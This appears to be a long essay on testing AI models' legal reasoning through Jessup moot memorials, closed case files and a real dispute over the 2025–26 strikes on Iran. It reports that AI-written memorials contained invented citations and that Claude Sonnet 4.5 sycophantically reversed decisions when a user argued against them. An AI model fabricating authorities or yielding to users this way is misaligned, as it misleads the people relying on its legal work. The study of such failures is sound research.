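The AI memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and some drew exceptional praise and near-perfect ratings. But Charlotin and Ridi report that the judges' written comments also revealed persistent factual inaccuracies, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

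Factual errors are the most surprising of these, because the model is given the Jessup Problem, which stipulates the facts. They would be serious in a case about force. For example, if a memorial on the 2018 Problem wrongly described the supply ship Covfefe as armed, that would change the argument about whether Rukaruku could lawfully sink it. An answer's analysis is superficial if it defines the *Caroline* test without assessing whether Rukaruku met it.

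Invented citations are harder to interpret because a model may apply a rule correctly to the facts and then cite a judgment that doesn't exist. That would be a serious error in a real court, but it differs from misunderstanding the rule. The ICJ has decided so few cases on self-defence that a specialist would spot an invented one at once, but an invented journal article or diplomatic letter could easily go unnoticed.

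Ten memorials are a small sample, especially when split between two models. Both models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so a current model could probably score higher. The faults may also have become rarer, but checking that would require a new trial.

### The Problem was probably not about force

ILSA's *Upcoming Webinar* (2025), a notice for a panel discussion with both researchers, says that the organisers engaged them in 2024 but doesn't name the season. Only the 2025 season, with memorials due in January 2025, fits the release dates of the models and the study. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after the 2024 season had ended, and Google introduced Gemini 2.0 that December. The study came out in June 2025.

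The 2025 Problem was the *Case Concerning the Naegea Sea*, a dispute between Ambrosia and Rovinia. The bench memorandum from ILSA covers four questions:

- whether the Court had jurisdiction over one of Ambrosia's claims;
- whether Rovinia could arrest and prosecute a former Ambrosian minister whom it accused of enforced disappearances;
- whether Rovinia's fishing licences were lawful, which depended on what rising seas do to maritime boundaries;
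- whether state immunity protected "The Falcon" from seizure and sale.

None of these is about the use of force. The reading list in ILSA's *Jessup 2025* includes the UN Charter, but not *Nicaragua*, *Oil Platforms* or *Armed Activities*.

A model that can write a full-length pleading from invented facts about immunity can presumably write one about self-defence. But the 2025 questions gave the models more precedents to work with. On a single point of jurisdiction, whether the dispute arose before or after a critical date, ILSA takes judges through decisions from 1938 to 2012 and gives the outcome of most of them. An advocate can argue much of that point by finding the closest precedent. Courts have decided little on the use of force, and lawyers disagree about the basic rules, so a memorial on force has to rely more on argument. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the models would have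 scored as well on the Ibra and the Covfefe.

### What a live season protects against

A live season is useful for testing AI mainly because of its timetable. Nobody outside the drafting process sees the Problem before September, and the memorandum setting out the organisers' expected arguments stays confidential for about another seven months. In 2025, ILSA told judges not to leave copies of the memorandum in public places or give it to teams, even after the teams' own national round had finished.

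This confidentiality lasts one season. It ended with the international rounds in April 2025, and the memorandum is now on ILSA's website, along with strong student memorials such as the *Memorial for Respondent* from 2025 and the *Memorial for Applicant* from 2026.

The dates for the three latest seasons come from Knowt's study notes, *Jessup 2025 Problem and Corrections and Clarifications*, and from ILSA's 2026 Problem, its 2027 schedule and the calendar in its *Jessup Competitors*.

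| Season | Date of the Problem | End of the international rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Naegea Sea | 16 September 2024 | April 2025 |
| 2026, Gordian Gorge | 15 September 2025 | 4 April 2026 |
| 2027 | 15 September 2026 (scheduled) | 4 April 2027 (scheduled) |

A model with a training cut-off of January 2026 can't have trained on the 2027 Problem. It may have trained on the 2026 Problem, but not on the official answers unless somebody leaked them. It may have trained on all the 2025 material. In the trial, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had cut-offs early enough to avoid this risk. OpenAI gave October 2023 for the first version of GPT-4o, and Google gave a date in the summer of 2024 for Gemini 2.0.

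A training cut-off in the middle of a season is less reassuring than the table suggests. Students discuss the Problem online during the competition, and many presumably paste it into chatbots, whose developers may train later models on those conversations. Developers also update models without renaming them, and the later stages of training can include text newer than the published cut-off. Evaluators should therefore record the exact model version and leave a margin of several months.

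Information from the confidential memorandum can also reach the AI through the people who run the test. The rules allow competition administrators to read the memorandum, and ILSA lists Charlotin as the Jessup's administrator for France. There is no sign that this affected the trial, and minimal human intervention leaves little room for hints. But if the trial is repeated, someone who has not read the memorandum should write the prompts.

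None of this keeps out commentary on the source conflict. ILSA chooses the winning proposal by January, and a committee then works on the Problem until June, so most of the writing is finished months before the release. The proposals must also be "timely", so in practice lawyers are already writing about the issues. The 2025 reading list includes reports on sea-level rise from 2023 and 2024, and a model with a cut-off in the summer of 2024 could have trained on at least the earlier one. That did no harm, because the reports discuss the law and not the Problem's invented facts, such as Rovinia's fishing licences. A Problem based on a recent war would be different, because lawyers may already have applied the law to the real events. The 2015 Problem appeared less than six months after Russia annexed Crimea, and lawyers had already published their conclusions about the annexation.

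### Web search removes most of the protection

During the season, a model with web search could find the Problem, students' notes and new articles on the conflict the Problem is based on. Once the season is over, it could also find the official answers, so its training cut-off would no longer matter much.

Turning off search solves this but makes the comparison with students unfair, because they may research freely. It also forces the model to cite from memory, which makes invented citations more likely. A high rate of them could reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability.

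As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could give the model a fixed library containing the full text of the treaties, judgments and articles on ILSA's reading list, with nothing published after the Problem, and block all other sources. This makes the citations easy to check, since every authority in the memorial is either in the library or came from the model's memory. For a Problem on force, the evaluator should decide in advance whether to include writing about the real conflict it is based on. Leaving that writing out prevents the model from finding a verdict on the conflict in the library, though the model still has what it learned in training.

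### New Problems on force are scarce

None of the three latest Jessup Problems was announced as being about the use of force between states. Neither the 2025 questions nor the issues the University of Mainz listed for 2026 concern it. ILSA's issues for 2027 include a coup, but a coup is a struggle within one state. Force between states could still appear in the background facts of the 2027 Problem.

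Three years without a use-of-force issue are too few to show that the organisers have lost interest in the subject. If force came up at random in one season out of three, there would be about a 30 percent chance of three seasons in a row without it. But a researcher can't plan a yearly test around the subject, because the Jessup supplies at most one new Problem a year, and that Problem has to cover four issues from the whole of international law.

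ILSA accepts proposals of up to 2,000 words for the Problem from individuals and groups, so AI researchers could propose a dispute about the use of force. If ILSA chose their proposal, they would help write both the Problem and the memorandum, but ILSA would own the result and keep editorial control. They would also know the expected arguments, which would be awkward if they then wanted to enter a model.

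Writing a private Problem gives the evaluator more control but takes a lot of work. On ILSA's timetable, drafting runs from January to June, work on the memorandum continues through the summer and autumn, and the authors then help to correct and clarify the facts. The evaluator can keep the Problem unpublished and use it for more than one season, provided that no developer trains on the test prompts. However, a private Problem lacks the Jessup's several hundred student teams and its large pool of experienced judges, who would be marking memorials anyway.

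### How a flawed memorial can score well

A "near-perfect" score is well above average for a Jessup memorial. ILSA's *2023 Memorial Judging Guide* (2023) describes a perfect score of 100 as extremely rare and gives 75 as the score for an average memorial.

Memorials with invented citations could be rated so highly because research is only one of the five sub-scores. If a judge notices several false citations and gives only 12 of the 20 points for research, but 18 in each of the other four categories, the memorial still gets 84 points, nine above average. A judge who doesn't look up the footnotes won't deduct anything for false citations.

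Other graders have had more explicit instructions. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared an AI's answers with those of a top human candidate in an Indian exam for Supreme Court advocates. The printed instructions required graders, who did not know which script was which, to verify that the cited authorities existed and were relevant, and to deduct marks for fabricated ones. A trial with moot court memorials could do the same and have a librarian check every citation before the judges begin.

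A single very high score is also weak evidence, because judges can differ widely. Starting with the 2026 season, ILSA discards any score that is 15 or more points from the average of the scores that memorial received. If three judges give a memorial 70, 72 and 95, the average is 79, so ILSA discards the 95. For a small group of AI memorials, the average over several judges is more informative than the highest score.

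The models may also have benefited from writing fluent English, since many of the students they competed with study in other languages. According to ILSA, a judge may ask whether a memorial comes from a school that teaches in another language and take the answer into account when assessing its grammar and language. This makes the competition fairer, but only if judges ask. A model could therefore place above many teams partly because it writes better English, without understanding the law any better.

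### Arguing a case and judging it

Even perfectly consistent grades would measure how well teams argue. ILSA's 2025 memorandum, like those of 1985 and 2018, sets out arguments for both sides. In it, ILSA asks judges to keep an open mind about arguments it doesn't list, but requires teams to support their arguments with facts and law. Judges can grade on this basis without deciding which state is right.

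Lawyers were arguing about whether moot courts should reward performance long before AI systems could take part. Alex Kozinski, then a US federal appeals judge, attacked moot court in *In Praise of Moot Court—Not!* (1997), mainly because its judges reward the better performance, while real judges decide which side should win under the law. Students may therefore learn how to impress a panel instead of how to find the argument that wins the case. Michael Hernandez, a law professor, replied in *In Defense of Moot Court* (1998) that moot courts train students in research, writing and oral argument. Marking performance makes sense for that purpose, since students don't choose their side.

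Hernandez has the better argument about students, but Kozinski's complaint is more serious when the competitor is a language model. A student who writes a convincing memorial has usually had to read the cases and can normally say which side is stronger, so the grade for advocacy is indirect evidence of judgement. It is much weaker evidence for a model, which can produce a fluent and well-organised page about a judgment that does not exist. The faults that the Jessup judges found are what one would expect if the writing is better than the analysis.

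Still, good advocacy takes legal reasoning as well as polish. To plead well, a model has to find the facts that support Rukaruku's case, connect them to a legal test and deal with the fact that Anduchenca had not attacked. A model that can't do this doesn't understand the dispute, so a low score is evidence of weak legal reasoning. A high score shows that the model meets a necessary condition for reasoning well, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

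The evaluator could easily get more out of the same exercise by asking the model, after it has written the memorial for Rukaruku, to write the government a confidential letter, as its lawyer, about its chances. In a good letter, the model would explain that the sinking of the Covfefe is much harder to defend than the capture of the Ibra, and how the answer depends on the theory of self-defence. A model that repeats its memorial in the letter has shown only that it can argue the case, not that it can assess it. The evaluator can mark the letter with a conditional answer key. Such a key doesn't suit a memorial, because an advocate is supposed to pick the most helpful theory.

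### Law professors who preferred AI answers

More recently, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a Stanford study by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), used blind grading to compare AI answers with those of 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The study used 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. Ten were about applying the law to new facts, and the rest were about cases and statutes, legal doctrine or policy.

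Each professor answered ten questions written by others, without doing research and spending no more than about three minutes writing each answer. Two AI systems answered the same questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook. The professors then saw anonymous pairs of answers, none of which included their own, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

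Some of the 2,918 comparisons were between the two AI systems. In those between AI and human answers, the AI answer won 75.33 percent of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, including the most sceptical, who chose them 56 percent of the time. The professors flagged 3.53 percent of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06 percent of human answers. The rate for human answers ranged from 1 to almost 40 percent across individual professors.

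Salinas and colleagues also checked whether style alone explained the professors' preference for the AI answers. They measured seven features of the text, including length, organisation, references to legal authority and confidence of tone, and used only these to predict how often an AI answer would win. The AI answers consistently won more often than predicted, and the difference was greatest where the predicted chance of winning was lowest. Length was the only feature associated with a significantly higher win rate, and answers that were easier to read did worse.

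Style, as measured here, doesn't explain the whole preference. The researchers conclude that content probably accounts for part of the rest, which is plausible. But the test controls only for counts of words and sentence patterns, so it would miss a well-chosen example or phrasing that sounds like a good textbook. The short time limit also matters, because the professors were writing quick replies and might have won more often with an hour and a library.

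The questions about new facts are the most relevant to moot courts. Gemini won 74.24 percent of the comparisons on those questions, slightly less than the 77.17 percent it won on questions about cases and statutes. Salinas and colleagues argue that a model can't answer questions about new facts well just by retrieving memorised responses, because the exact facts are typically not in its training data. They didn't test this by changing the facts and asking again. First-year contract law is also among the most heavily documented subjects, and NotebookLM, which had the textbook, did no better than Gemini. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that the underlying model had already learned the material.

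In both the study and the Jessup trial, experts who didn't know the author often rated AI legal writing highly. The findings on its depth differ, and the length of the texts may be one reason. The study's researchers told the models to aim for about 90 words, while a Jessup memorial can have 9,500 words of legal argument. A short answer has little room for invented citations, and nobody expects it to anticipate an opponent's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also newer than the two models in the Jessup trial and reasons at length before it answers, so improvement in the models may explain part of the difference.

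### Students use AI too

A repeat of the Jessup trial might lack a purely human baseline, because students can now use AI to write their memorials. If half the teams had help from a chatbot, a model with an average score would have matched a mixture of human and machine work.

ILSA's summaries of the Jessup rule changes for 2026 and 2027 don't mention AI. No heading in its *Official Rules* for 2026 names AI either, although the general rules on outside assistance and plagiarism may apply to some uses. By contrast, the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), which runs the Manfred Lachs Space Law Moot Court Competition, has a specific policy. IISL's *MLMC Moot Court AI Policy 2025* (2025) requires teams to state what they used AI tools for. All members and coaches must sign the statement, and a false or incomplete one leads to disqualification. Judges may use detection software, but they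 are supposed to rely mainly on their own assessment of whether the work is authentic.

Teams' statements about their AI use would let a researcher compare AI memorials with those of teams that reported little or no use. The comparison would depend on the students' honesty, and on those teams being as good as the others. Memorials written without AI by recruited students under supervision would be a safer baseline, but an expensive one. Memorials from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 are free and almost certainly written by humans, but they answer old Problems, and a model may have been trained on those Problems and the winning memorials.

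## AI models asked to decide a case from a closed file

A memorial shows how well a model can argue for an assigned side, but to decide a case, the model has to choose an outcome and answer the strongest arguments of the side it rules against. An advocate for Rukaruku can mention the Covfefe's cargo of food and bedding only briefly, but a judge has to consider it fully because Anduchenca will emphasize it in its memorial.

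An evaluator can test a model's legal reasoning with a closed file, which contains all the facts, law and arguments that the model may use. Two models, or a model and a human judge, can then decide the case from the same material. The evaluator can also change one item in the file and see whether the decision changes.

### A war crimes appeal that human judges had already decided

The best-known closed-file test of an AI model began as an experiment on people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal before an international tribunal. Fictitious briefs confined the dispute to one easily understood legal issue. The researchers made four versions of the file by varying whether a precedent agreed or conflicted with the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic,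 a legally irrelevant difference.

The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and ignored sympathy for the defendant.

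In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran ran the same experiment on GPT-4o. According to Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), the file contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and the two researchers edited.

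Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a good judge. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a model that decides like a student is probably worse than a judge. This assumes that the judges departed from precedent out of wisdom, whereas Spamann and Klöhn call the sympathy effect a bias. The experiment can't show whether it was wisdom or bias, and only about eight of the 32 judges decided each of the four versions.

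A test of legal reasoning only needs to show whether the decision depended on the law in the file, and GPT-4o's did. Sympathy did not sway GPT-4o, but this may not hold for other roles and models. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases. Defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them, and the jurors' ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their verdicts.

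### How well did the file disguise the real case?

Spamann and Klöhn describe the case file as a real appeals case with "minor modifications", and Posner and Saran identify the court as the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. That tribunal publishes its judgments, and lawyers have written about them at length. GPT-4o may well have trained on the original decision and on commentary about it, in which case the test is contaminated by the model's prior exposure to the real conflict behind the file.

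Even so, a remembered outcome can't explain the main result. A model that only repeated the tribunal's decision would have given the same answer whichever outcome the precedent supported. GPT-4o's answer changed with the precedent, so it was using the file. Memory could still have made the model more likely to uphold or overturn the conviction in every version, so the difference between versions is better evidence than any single answer.

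The finding on sympathy is less secure. The 2016 article on the experiment was published seven years before GPT-4o's training cut-off, and its abstract describes the defendant's characteristics as legally irrelevant. If GPT-4o recognised the experiment, it could have known which factor it was supposed to ignore. There is no evidence that this happened, but using an invented case with an unpublished design would rule out the possibility.

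The task also required only limited reasoning. The case raised a single, simple issue, so a model could score well by checking whether the lower court's decision matched the precedent. A harder version would change a fact so that the precedent no longer applied, although its wording still seemed to fit. A model that still followed the precedent would have missed the reason for the earlier court's decision.

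### GPT-5 and the law of a car accident

Posner and Saran's later study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model on a more technical question. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim, which lawyers call a choice-of-law question. The experiment varied which law was correct, whether the judge had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard, and which party deserved sympathy.

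Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. They also found no sympathy effect, so the idea that human judges follow their sympathies has less support than the war crimes experiment alone would suggest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report on a lecture by Posner, describes the human judges' outcomes as inconsistent, with occasional errors of fact or law.

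Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may still be using discretion that the law allows. The perfect score therefore shows that the model can apply settled doctrine to a set of facts, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model handles cases where the doctrine leaves room for judgement. The states and their laws were also real, and the judges' experiment had been in print since 2022.

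Consistency is easier to measure than correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional criminal cases, and their sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. The researchers used the judges' average sentence as their benchmark, which is reasonable for prison terms, but rulings on whether a strike was lawful can't be averaged.

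### ChatGPT as arbitrators in a commercial moot

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Legal Decisionmaking* (2024) reports a case study in which ChatGPT acted as the arbitrators and decided a problem from the Willem C. Vis International Commercial Arbitration Moot, a student competition about business disputes. Its lessons concern the limits of the technology at the time, whether the process was fair to the parties, and whether courts would enforce an award that an AI had helped to write.

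These are practical questions about arbitration. The case study is an early example of a model deciding a moot case, but testing its reasoning requires repeated decisions on controlled versions of the same file. The test must also account for the quality of the advocates' writing, since an AI arbitrator might favour whichever team wrote better.

### How much does the better advocate matter?

A judge who always rules for the better advocate isn't deciding the case, but judges should still be open to persuasion. Norton told Rapoport that she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments.

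Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where models fall between these extremes. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Then 20 set-ups of these or other models acted as judges. For each of the 24,000 trials, the researchers drew a case at random and one argument for each side, always from different advocates.

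Every advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from 50 percent. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, the score is 0.25, and the maximum score is 0.5.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate of a pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time. The table shows five of the judges, with reasoning settings in brackets. The researchers ran the last two tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

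| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Decisions that changed when the sides swapped order | Decisions that changed after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro (high) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

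GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column but the least independent in the other two. It favoured the stronger advocate only weakly, probably because it was bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and its decisions depended heavily on the order of the arguments. The largest models were also hard to persuade, but they kept to their decisions when they heard only the other side, which suggests they had formed a view of the case. The first test alone would not distinguish them from GPT-5-nano.

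To separate the effect of order from ordinary randomness, Suttle and Lillis compare it with how often each model gave its most common answer when it received no arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 97 percent, so two identical runs would disagree at most about 6 percent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), far less than the 18 percent of decisions that changed with the order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 92 percent, so identical runs could disagree up to about 15 percent of the time, more than the 11 percent that changed. Gemini's apparent sensitivity to order may therefore be only randomness. Running each file several times in the same order would show whether it is.

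Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55 percent of the time when the prompt included that decision followed by a user's argument against it, compared with 11 percent when the prompt included the argument without the earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An evaluator's follow-up question, such as "are you sure?", may therefore test a model's deference more than its view of the law.

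Legal content explains part of why some advocate models did better than others. The researchers had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though the difference was usually small. Human opinion added little to the explanation. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the AI judges rated GPT-4o lowest.

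These were real cases, and a model might know how some of them ended. A model that relied on remembered outcomes should be hardest to persuade on American cases, which it probably knows best. But in most set-ups the advocate mattered more in the American cases than in the Irish ones, although few of these differences were statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis didn't assess whether argument improved the decisions, and they had no senior lawyers or judges for comparison. They conclude that how persuadable a judge ought to be is ultimately a political question.

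### A closed file for the Ibra and the Covfefe

The law can partly answer that question in a problem on the use of force if the file states which theory of self-defence applies. In the 2018 Problem, Rukaruku's plea of self-defence fails, however well its lawyers write, if an armed attack must already have occurred. Under the looser test its case is plausible, and a good memorial may reasonably decide the outcome. The evaluator should therefore expect advocacy to have almost no effect under the strict test but can tolerate some effect under the looser one.

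The file would contain the agreed facts, the relevant Charter articles, extracts from the main judgments, and one memorial for each side. The memorials should be the same length and contain the same number of arguments, because some of the AI judges that Suttle and Lillis tested favoured the side with more arguments, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer. The question should cover only self-defence, since Resolution 3790 might make the strikes lawful on other grounds. The model considers each theory in a separate conversation, and a conditional answer key gives the expected result for each.

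The evaluator then changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the file | What should happen to the decision |
|---|---|
| The other side's memorial comes first | Nothing |
| One side's memorial becomes weaker | Nothing if an attack must come first; perhaps a change under the looser test |
| General Tovarish becomes an elected president | Nothing |
| The Ibra sinks a Rukarukan warship before Rukaruku has used any force | The lack of a prior attack no longer defeats the plea |
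| The file prescribes a different theory | It follows the new theory |

The third change corresponds to the sympathetic defendant. How Anduchenca's leader came to power may affect how a reader feels about the country, but not whether Rukaruku could lawfully sink its ships. The fourth, a paired variant, tests whether the model notices a decisive fact when it must also attend to both memorials. The evaluator must update both memorials to match, or one will contain a denial of an attack that is now part of the facts.

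Human raters often disagree about quality, so it is safer to create a weaker memorial than to find one. The evaluator can take a strong memorial and replace the sentences that apply the law to the facts, such as the observation that Rukaruku had known about the submarine for eight weeks, with neutral filler of the same length. Both versions then state the same law, but the edited one is worse for a known reason.

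In an invented example, a model decides the case 100 times under the looser test, and each side has the stronger memorial in half of the runs. Rukaruku wins 35 of the 50 runs in which its memorial is stronger and 20 of the 50 in which it is weaker. The stronger memorial therefore wins 65 of the 100 runs (35 for Rukaruku and 30 for Anduchenca), which gives a persuadability of 0.15. That could be acceptable in a close case, but under the strict theory the same score would mean that the model had repeatedly sided with the better-written memorial despite a rule that should have settled the case.

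### Is following a supplied rule too easy?

The obvious objection to naming a theory in the file is that the model no longer has to face the question on which lawyers disagree most. In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the models had law to follow and followed it. The law on the use of force gives them much less to follow, and even the few ICJ judgments on self-defence formally bind only the parties to each case.

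The objection is partly right. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that strong models can already apply a supplied rule when the facts plainly fit it, so a file that asks only whether an attack has occurred may be too easy for them. But applying a theory takes judgment even when the file names it. Under the *Caroline* test, the model still has to decide whether eight weeks left time to deliberate, and under any theory it has to decide whether sinking an unarmed ship was necessary. The Chinese civil cases also showed that models can fail to use a rule despite having knowledge of it.

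Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules*, ran five experiments with new short cases. They found that some models responded to both the text and the purpose of a rule when judging whether somebody had broken it, as people do. This matters for Article 51 because the dispute over anticipatory self-defence is partly about whether the article's words or its purpose should prevail.

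The evaluator can make the file harder by adding an invented ICJ judgment, clearly labelled as hypothetical, that adopts one theory in a dispute with somewhat different facts. The judgment would adopt the strict theory in half of the files and the looser one in the other half. This applies Spamann and Klöhn's precedent factor to a question that real courts have left open. A good decision would explain how far the new judgment applies to Rukaruku and why, rather than simply match its result.

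Evaluators need a separate test of how a model chooses between theories, using a file that prescribes none, so that the model has to pick one and defend it. They can't mark the choice right or wrong against an answer key, but they can repeat the question with the memorials in a different order or of different quality. If the model adopts the strict reading whenever Anduchenca's memorial comes last and the looser one whenever Rukaruku's does, its choice depends on the order of the memorials, even if it argues well for each reading.

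## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026: what a real dispute adds

Lawyers assessing the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, or the war that Israel and the United States began in February 2026, had to gather for themselves the facts, law and arguments that a closed file supplies. The dispute resembles the 1985 Problem, in which Mirva bombs Icbam's nuclear weapons plant, but the governments disagree about most of the facts that the Problem stipulates.

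### What happened and what the governments pleaded

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025 in an operation called Rising Lion. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. (Askar and Hamilton (2025), in *Jus Ad Bellum*, a reading list for law students, date the American strikes to 21 June, because it was still evening in Washington. A grader should accept both dates.)

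In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Danon (2025) sent the Security Council a letter in which Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, wrote of an "existential and imminent threat". Sa'ar said that reliable intelligence showed Iran speeding up secret work on nuclear weapons, and that this was the last chance to stop it. He also described the operation as part of an ongoing armed conflict, citing the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024 and attacks by armed groups that Iran supports.

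The United States invoked collective self-defence. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), Dorothy Shea wrote that the United States had acted to defend Israel, aimed only at the nuclear programme, and exhausted peaceful measures.

On 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury and Israel began Operation Roaring Lion. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) confirms that Israeli forces killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, the same day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire held from April to July, and the war was still unresolved in early November, according to Reuters' *Iran says US peace contacts continue* (2026).

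Both governments wrote to the Security Council again on 10 March. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Michael Waltz called the operation the latest stage of an existing conflict. He also claimed that the United States was defending itself as well as Israel, a point Shea had made only in passing. In Israel's letter, quoted in Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026), Sa'ar argued that it would soon have been impossible to defend effectively against Iran. Israel had now argued twice in nine months that it was acting at the last chance. Both claims could be true, since Iran could have rebuilt what it lost, but a judge would want to see the evidence.

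The fullest American defence came on 21 April, when Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). His argument has five steps:

1. Iran had carried out armed attacks on the United States and Israel for years, both directly and through armed groups.
2. These attacks had started an armed conflict, which was under way by June 2025 at the latest.
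3. A conflict ends only when the fighting stops with some stability and permanence. The ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for negotiations, and all sides went on planning for more fighting.
4. During an ongoing conflict, a state doesn't have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that its force is necessary and proportionate.
5. Even if it did, the strikes would pass, given the scale of the threat and the danger of nuclear weapons.

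Rubinstein explicitly says the United States does not rely on imminence. In his view, a state facing a hostile government cannot be required to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch.

### The replies

Amir Saeid Iravani wrote in the *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, 2025) that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack by Iran, so neither could claim individual or collective self-defence. He called the nuclear programme peaceful and denied that diplomacy had failed, because Israel attacked on 13 June while Iran was preparing for a round of talks on 15 June. After the first strikes of 2026, Iran invoked Article 51 itself, as L'Orient Today reported.

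Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues instead that Israel's action in June 2025 was lawful self-defence under both Article 51 and customary law.

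Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, answers Rubinstein's memorandum at length in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. He disputes most of the five steps:

- *The earlier attacks.* Iran's barrage of April 2024 followed a deadly Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus, and Iran justified the one in October by earlier Israeli attacks. As for the armed groups, the ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that supplying weapons is not an armed attack, and Rubinstein mostly doesn't show why Iran was responsible for what the groups did.
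- *The end of the fighting.* Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities. But President Trump had announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended.
- *Conflict and attack.* "Armed conflict" is a term from the jus in bello, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough to create one. It doesn't follow that a state in an armed conflict may use whatever force it likes without justifying it. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, and nobody thinks that this made Russia's invasion lawful.
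- *Necessity.* Omani mediators said shortly before the attack of February 2026 that technical talks would continue the following week.

Israel's defenders have answers to some of this. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, argues that Iran was substantially involved in the armed groups' attacks, the standard for treating those attacks as Iran's own. The Ministry also holds that Israel's June 2025 operation would have been necessary and proportionate even if no conflict had existed, so its case does not depend on the fourth step. Wars also often pause for a ceasefire during negotiations that fail, and a president's announcement may be more a boast than a legal act.

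The fourth step is the weakest part of the memorandum. Rubinstein supports it with a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan said that a state which has lawfully begun to defend itself against an armed group need not reassess before each action whether an attack is imminent. He was talking about armed groups, not states, and he did not say that a state may stop asking whether force is necessary and proportionate. Finucane points out that the American government wrote that year that both requirements still apply during an ongoing conflict.

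### A theory missing from the 2018 answer key

ILSA's guide to the 2018 Problem gives a result under each of three theories about when a state may act before it is attacked. Rubinstein's argument fits none of them because he denies that the United States acted first, so a conditional answer key for the February 2026 strikes would need a fourth row. The key below is an illustration.

| If the law is that ... | The answer depends on ... |
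|---|---|
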